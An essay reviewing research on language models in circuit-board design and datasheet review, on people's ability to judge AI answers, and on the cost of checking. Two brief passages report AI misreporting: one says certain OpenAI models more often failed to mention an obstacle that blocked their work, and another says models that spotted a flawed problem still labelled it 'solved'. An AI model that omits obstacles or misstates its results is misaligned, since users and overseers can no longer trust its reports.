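Designing a board from datasheets is much harder for the models than looking things up in them and comparing them. In *HWE-Bench*, Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) collected 300 published board designs, rewrote each as a list of requirements, and gave six models the requirements with cleaned-up datasheets for the components. The models had to divide the board into modules, assign components to each and connect all the pins. Software then checked the connections against fixed rules and simulated the circuit.

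On average, the designs passed 72 percent of the rule checks and 59 percent of the simulations. But the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only 8 percent of whole designs right. Errors accumulate across checks, as they do when comparing many specifications. This model passed 78 percent of the rule checks on average, and at that rate a board would pass ten independent checks about 8 percent of the time.

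The models connected pins with standard names well, probably because those names were common in the published code they were trained on. They did worse with multipurpose pins and with chips that have several ground pins, all of which need connecting. Some failures may be false rejections, because the rules describe one expected design and, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can have many correct ones. The models are also about a year old. Even so, a complete set of datasheets didn't make them good at circuit design.

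HWE-Bench runs its checks at the end and uses them for scoring. *From Natural Language to Real Schematics* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checks to correct the design as it develops. Its system designs power converters, which change one voltage into another. Ordinary code calculates the component values from textbook formulas. For each position in the circuit, the system writes a "contract", a list of the ratings a part must have, and searches a distributor's catalogue for real parts that satisfy it. Then it simulates the circuit.

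Suppose the contract specifies a transistor rated at 40 V, but the simulation shows brief peaks of 45 V. The system raises the rating in the contract and searches again. If no part fits, it recalculates the circuit. When it runs out of attempts, it returns its best design with a list of unresolved problems, which is more useful than a confident answer that omits them.

On two converters, a language model working alone verified 22.2 percent of its components and passed none of the simulations. The full system verified 98.6 percent and passed all of them. Two designs are a very small sample, and a system that adjusts a circuit until the simulation passes should do well on simulations. Still, the result shows that a wrong component value need not reach the final design if a later step can send it back.

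### When every run makes the same mistake

DRCY, the commercial system from AllSpice, reviews circuit diagrams after an engineer has drawn them. It divides a diagram into groups of related components, such as a voltage regulator and the parts around it, and finds a datasheet for each component. One model picks the useful pages and another summarises them. A third scores the summary out of 10, and if the score is too low, the system tries another copy of the datasheet, up to five times in all.

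Several copies of a reviewing model then check each group pin by pin against a checklist, and another model combines their findings. It gives more weight to problems that several copies reported and rechecks those that only one copy found. The engineer gets comments on the diagram, with a verdict for each pin and a link to the datasheet. Reviewing a typical ten-page diagram takes less than 20 minutes.

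Dumont and colleagues report that large manufacturers, a self-driving vehicle company and a space company use DRCY, but they give no accuracy figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many faults it misses or how many of its comments are false alarms. Customers' willingness to use it is some evidence that its comments are worth reading, but little evidence about the faults it misses.

Combining runs removes only the errors that vary from run to run, as with GPT-5.4's repeated reviews of chip code. If each of three runs independently misreads a pin 10 percent of the time, at least two are wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they misread it for the same reason, the majority is wrong as often as a single run.

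The copies in DRCY also work from the same summary of the datasheet. If the summary gives a 1 µF capacitor as 1 mF, every copy starts from the wrong value. The scoring step might not catch this, because it scores a summary on how well it covers the pins, features and example circuits, and a complete summary can still contain a wrong number.

Repeating an analysis doesn't always expose an error, as a test by Pandey and Mody shows. They invented a carmaker with 44,318 lines of purchasing records and made two of its plastic parts too expensive for their weight. When they gave eight models the prepared records and a single request to find the overpriced parts, only 8 of 24 runs found both. Claude Opus 4.8 misread the weight of one of the parts from its drawing as 0.58 kg instead of 0.68 kg in all three of its runs, so repeating the analysis as a check would have made a user more confident in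 the wrong weight.

Their remedy was a staged procedure in which models only sort the files and read the drawings, while ordinary code selects comparable parts, fits a line of price against weight and calculates the savings. It found both parts in all 24 runs, and with seven of the eight models it gave exactly the same answer every time, for as little as a third of a cent. When one part's weight was missing from every file, the procedure listed the part as unresolved, whereas a model working from the single request had once made up a weight and calculated a saving from it.

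The identical answer put the savings at €292,534 a year, 6 percent above the true €276,007, and Pandey and Mody haven't yet found out why. For another part, the code used the weight from a superseded drawing. An earlier version had a worse fault that hid one of the two overpriced parts in every run with seven different models. The code included that part when fitting the line, so the part's high price pulled the line towards it and made the price look normal. Pandey and Mody knew the part was missing because they had planted it themselves, but a company with real purchasing records would not have known.

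Pandey founded the company behind the staged design, and the two of them developed and tested it on the same invented data, so it may perform less well on other data. The comparison still supports their main point that a fixed procedure makes results repeatable, but whether those results are correct depends on the people who wrote the procedure.

### Who supplies the expertise

Qiao and Dick set the criteria in DEVICES, and some of their choices are open to argument. If a datasheet doesn't give the highest signal voltage a chip may produce, their criterion uses the typical supply voltage instead. If it doesn't give the highest voltage that the receiving chip accepts in normal operation, the criterion can use the absolute maximum rating. Both substitutions make it easier for a design to pass, and the second could approve a voltage that the chip will survive but may not work at. An engineer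 who reads the criterion can see these substitutions and change them, whereas a chatbot that made the same ones in a single reply might not mention them.

The criteria also cover only part of what a designer has to decide. DEVICES reads text and tables but not graphs, so it can't check switching regulators, whose efficiency manufacturers usually print as curves. It also ignores packages and how a product will be used. It wouldn't detect that two versions of the AP2112 have swapped pins, the kind of error DRCY checks for, or that a 15 mV output error matters because the sensor uses the 1.2 V supply as a reference. The user also has to describe the connections correctly. Some heart-rate sensors need separate supplies for their electronics and their light source, and DEVICES can't check a supply the user hasn't described.

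A pass therefore means that the system found no incompatibility among the items it checks. For the battery sensor in the freezer, it would compare the parts' temperature ranges and report the range they share. The designer would still have to know that the freezer is at −20 °C. The system would probably miss the loss of charge in cold alkaline batteries, because battery makers tend to show it in a graph.

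DEVICES seems to move expertise more than replace it. Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, and DEVICES divides the work the same way. Specialists decide once which specifications matter for a type of connection, and software applies their decision to every later design. A hobbyist could get a sound voltage check without knowing why it is necessary, so far fewer people would need the expertise. But a mistake in a criterion, like a bias in a popular chatbot, would spread to every design that relies on it.

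A model might eventually write the criteria too. With the plain question in Qiao and Dick's test, GPT-5.4 had to decide what to check, and its choices varied from run to run. A stronger model could do much better if it had to draft a checklist and then follow it, and an engineer can review a one-page checklist faster than a whole design. None of these studies tried that. The reviewer would still have to notice what the checklist lacks, such as a line for the lowest temperature, and specialists who write criteria can overlook the same thing. If a sensor then fails in a freezer, they can add the line so that all later designs are checked for it.

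## Whether the person asking can tell when the advice is wrong

Most people who ask a chatbot about a regulator have no specialist to write them a checklist, so they can judge the reply only by what they already know. A reply that wrongly gives the dropout voltage of the 1.2 V version as 270 mV reads just like one that gives the correct 650 mV. An engineer who has used dozens of regulators might find 270 mV suspiciously good for such a low output voltage, but a hobbyist who needs to ask probably doesn't know enough to notice.

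### Judging an answer by how it reads

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people without specialist knowledge can judge a model's answers. Its 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are long out of date, and they got only 50 to 63 percent of the questions right because the researchers picked many that the models were unsure of.

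Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations trusted the right one more 59 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which participants couldn't see, favoured the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. So the explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

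Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging answers. Participants trusted a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words) more than a short one, and a short one more than a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But they picked out the right answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with bare answers, which is practically no difference. An engineer might do better with a long explanation because it contains more statements to check. Most of these participants didn't know the subjects well enough to check them.

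On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. The models usually scored about 50 percent, well above that, so participants had some sense of which answers were weak but usually didn't know the right ones.

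When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of each explanation to the model's own probability, people got better at telling which answers to trust, but their own answers didn't improve. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) similarly argues that lessons on where models tend to fail can teach people when to avoid a model, but their final accuracy may stay the same because they can't solve the problem themselves. Someone choosing a regulator is in a better position because they can check a doubtful dropout voltage in the datasheet.

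### Students and working engineers

People with some training do better, at least on basic questions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students GPT-5.1's solutions to four physics questions. Two of the solutions were wrong, and the students accepted these 7.9 percent of the time. They rejected the correct solutions 21.1 percent of the time.

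But the students knew that their task was to judge the solutions, and half of the solutions were wrong. If only 5 of 100 had been wrong, most of the solutions they rejected would have been correct, as with the reviews of chip code. In ordinary use, nobody would warn them to check the solutions, so they would probably reject fewer and miss more errors.

Mistakes were more common among students who used AI more often, which Deutsch and Oca interpret as a weaker ability to detect errors. Their data don't quite support that, because the score counts all four judgements and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. These students may instead have been too suspicious, or worse at physics.

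Errors in longer technical answers seem harder to spot. Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions nearly 40 percent of the time. Participants often preferred those answers to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

Engineers at work have checks that can catch errors they miss when reading. *Controlling Context* (2025), an interview study of engineers who use AI to write software and design chips, began from the hypothesis that accuracy would be a main concern. Seven of the engineers gave opinions on accuracy, but none saw inaccuracy as a reason not to use the tools. The paper connects this with their existing checks. Verification takes up more than half of the effort in chip development, and it catches mistakes whether a person or a model made them. A hobbyist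 using the same chatbot doesn't have a verification team.

### When a person makes the result worse

Adding a human judge to a good adviser can make the decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

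People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both effects, using AI systems of equal accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, at least one of the person and the AI would have been right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust could have reached those figures. People came close with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

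The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them can have involved anything like a current chatbot. If the pattern still holds, a hobbyist who overrules a good chatbot on instinct will usually make the choice worse, while an experienced designer who does so may improve it. Looking up a figure is different because it brings in information that both the person and the chatbot may have lacked.

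In most of the experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person chose between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think it would work better to give each the parts they are good at, but only three experiments tried this, and the gain could have been due to chance. For the battery sensor, the chatbot could compare the regulators, and the owner could supply facts that only they know, such as that the sensor will hang in a freezer.

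### Is judging a product easier than designing one?

A buyer who can't design a regulator can still notice that a board is dead. In that sense judging is far easier than designing, and the buyer might reasonably plan to try the recommended part. But in 2022 John Wentworth argued on the forum LessWrong that buyers often can't judge products even after using them. His example was the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with a single hose.

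The unit cools some of the room's air and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Air from outside then leaks in to replace what the unit has blown out. Each cubic metre that leaves carries away heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, and each cubic metre that leaks in brings heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is. So, roughly:

share of the heat removal lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) / (exhaust − indoor temperature)

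At 30 °C outside, 20 °C inside and 37 °C in the exhaust, the loss is 10/17, or 59 percent. A second hose avoids it by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. According to Wentworth, who restated the claim in *Preregistration* (2022), buyers feel the cool air and don't connect the unit with the hot air entering elsewhere, so manufacturers have no reason to fix the flaw.

Wentworth then tested his own unit with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50 percent, and probably about 100 percent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the prediction was wrong. The first two rows below use the measure he had chosen in advance, and the others use the room with the unit off as a baseline.

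| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor minus indoor temperature, low fan | 11.4 °C | 12.6 °C | 10% |
| The same, high fan | 10.4 °C | 12.3 °C | 19% |
| High fan, minus the 7.3 °C difference with the unit off | 3.1 °C | 5.0 °C | about 60% |
| High fan, fall in indoor temperature compared with the unit off | 1.4 °C | 2.8 °C | about 100% |

Wentworth prefers the last row, since the room stayed much cooler than the outdoors even with the unit off, perhaps because the rooms next door were cooler. The correction is sensible, but he made it after seeing the results and warns readers to be suspicious of it. The last two rows differ because it was cooler outside when the unit was off.

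One commenter, who had designed consumer products, objected that the single-hose unit did its job. It brought the room to about 19 °C, cooler than most people want, and anyone willing to pay for a two-hose unit can already buy one. The commenter also thought Wentworth was ignoring packaging and shipping costs. Wentworth replied that a hose costs at most $20 on a machine that sells for $300 to $500. He considers that obviously worthwhile unless the gain is well below 30 percent, which it was on the measure he chose in advance.

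A flaw in one part of a design also doesn't settle which product is better overall. *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review*, from the testing site RTINGS, found a two-hose unit about evenly matched with a Black+Decker rival, even though the two-hose design is better in theory.

The example supports part of Wentworth's claim. Buyers can easily tell when a product fails visibly, but if they only feel the air, they can't tell how much cooling they are losing, because they have nothing to compare it with. Yet Wentworth, who understood the flaw and hung nine thermometers around the room, was also wrong about how much it would affect his own measure.

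The AP2112 regulator would be a hidden flaw in the battery-powered sensor. The sensor would work on the first day, and the owner would replace the batteries within four years without suspecting the regulator.

### Asking the chatbot how sure it is

People who can't judge an answer themselves can ask the chatbot how confident it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model's confidence may match its error rate on average without showing which answers are wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, models typically have higher confidence in the right one 70 to 85 percent of the time. That is better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants managed, but to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, a model would still have to withhold more than half of its correct answers, or at least 38 of the 75 correct ones in every 100 answers.

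Some of the methods used to measure confidence for those figures need access to the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues note that asking the model to state its confidence in words tends to work less well. Their participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", even when the researchers had assigned the phrases regardless of how confident the model was. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the result.

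Citations are more useful, but only if the user opens them. The early ChatGPT linked to a real datasheet for wire colours that weren't in it. A user who asks for the page, the table row and the version of the part can check the figure in a minute. If the chatbot can't name the row, or the row gives a different figure, the user has reason to doubt the answer.

A more awkward case is a chatbot that could not read the document. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. Telling a chatbot to list anything it couldn't open is therefore worthwhile, though instructions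 written by a user may not work as well. The user can also ask for a detail that is hard to guess, such as the revision code at the foot of the datasheet's last page.

### "Are you sure?" and second opinions

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is easy, but the answer is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and when challenged it changes half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it changes 5 that were wrong and 9 that were right. Most of the changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one, even though the chatbot is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The changed answers are still worth looking up, because 5 of the 14 were originally wrong, compared with 10 of all 100.

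Asking the question again in a new conversation avoids pressuring the model to back down, but it doesn't reveal errors the model makes every time. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 basic mechanics questions a hundred times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time.

Asking a chatbot what might be wrong with the problem is a better way to challenge it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that they had made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, a gauge showed the end of a beam had moved down 2.84 mm, but the other data implied it had moved up 3.49 mm. The models had to finish with "solved" or "cannot solve", without any warning that a problem might be faulty.

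Three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they were given in total. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still reported the status as "solved". A user who skips to the result, or a program that reads only the status, would miss the contradiction.

Yang and Wang later retested four models, offering the word "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asking them to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. But three also solved fewer of the valid ones, so even a neutral request to look for faults can make a model less reliable on valid problems.

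In the same test, the reliability of a second opinion depended heavily on which model gave it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. A model's skill at solving valid problems only roughly predicted how well it rejected impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only seven.

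A user who asks a weak model for a second opinion may take its agreement as confirmation when the model has missed the flaw. If the two models disagree, the user knows that something needs checking but may not know which to believe. The user can look up a dropout voltage in the datasheet, but there may be nothing to look up for a question about missing requirements.

### When a check pays

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of asking. A check is worthwhile on average when it saves more than it costs:

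p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that the check catches the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of the check. If there is a 1 percent risk of an error that would force a company to redesign a circuit board, and the redesign costs $44,000, the average that Qiao and Dick cite, then a check that always catches the error is worth up to 0.01 × 1 × $44,000, or $440.

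The $44,000 figure is less reliable than it looks. Qiao and Dick take it from a 2018 white paper by Mentor, a Siemens company that sells software for checking board designs. A SemiWiki article promoting the same software traces the figure to the research firm Lifecycle Insights in September 2018. In *The New “Shift-Left” Multi-Dimensional PCB Design-Verification Platform*, a Mentor manager named the firm's analyst, Chad Jackson, and told Wong that the cost of redesigning a high-end board can approach six figures.

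Later figures are similar but not independent. *Fragmented Feedback Loops* (Weglarz, 2024), published by the design software company Altium, cites an average of $46,000 from Lifecycle Insights. *The 2021 Shift-Left Strategy for Electronics Benchmark Report* (Lifecycle Insights, 2021) says the cost varies significantly with the complexity of the board. So $44,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for a company with a fairly complex product, though it comes from a source that sellers of checking software like to quote. For a simple board that costs $2,000 to redo, the same check is worth at most $20.

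Most checks also miss some errors. If a reader catches 60 percent of errors, roughly the rate in Kabir and colleagues' study, the check is worth $264 instead of $440. A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. After a check that catches 90 percent, the remaining risk is 0.1 percent, so even a perfect second check is worth only $44.

False alarms further reduce the check's value. If it wrongly faults 21 percent of correct answers, as the students did, and each false alarm takes $100 of an engineer's time to dismiss, false alarms cost about $21 per correct answer.

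By the same formula, a quick check can be nearly useless to the people who most need one. A hobbyist can read a chatbot's reasoning in five minutes, but gains almost nothing from doing so if d is close to zero. Paying $200 for an engineer who catches 80 percent of the errors would be worthwhile for the average company board, where it saves $352, but not for a single hobby project.

The loss from wrong advice has to include harm to other people, which someone deciding how much to check may leave out. If a homemade smoke detector fails, the loss could include people's lives as well as the price of a new board. This is why licensed engineers have a duty to check, even when a check would cost more than it saves.

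### From one datasheet row to ten years of use

Technical questions differ enormously in what it costs to check an answer. The times below are rough estimates for a small circuit board.

| Question | What settles it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum dropout voltage of the 1.2 V version? | One row of the datasheet | A minute |
| Does this software package do what I need? | A trial run, after checking who publishes it | Minutes to hours |
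| Which of three regulators meets my requirements? | About 20 datasheet values | An hour |
| Can this part replace that one? | Both datasheets, pin by pin, then a trial on the board | Hours to a day |
| Will the whole circuit work? | Automated checks or simulation, then several test boards | Days to weeks |
| Have I left out a requirement? | An experienced designer, or a trial where the product will be used | Days, with no clear end |
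| Will it still work in ten years? | Return records, or long tests on many boards | Months to years |

A hobbyist can do nearly as well as an expert on the first question if told which row to read. A chatbot is useful here even if it is sometimes wrong, because finding the row takes most of the effort and checking it is quick. For questions further down the table, checking depends more on experience, so the person asking has less reason to trust their own verdict.

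Reliability is hard for experts to judge too. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 boards fail within a year, a company has to run about 300 boards for a year with no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of all 300 surviving would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Engineers speed up the test by running the boards hot, but they must assume that heat causes the same failures as age. Someone who builds one sensor learns only whether that one lasted.

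When no affordable check would catch the error, the person can still reduce the loss. A company can order five boards before it orders a thousand, and the sensor's owner can write the date on the batteries and look at them after a year.
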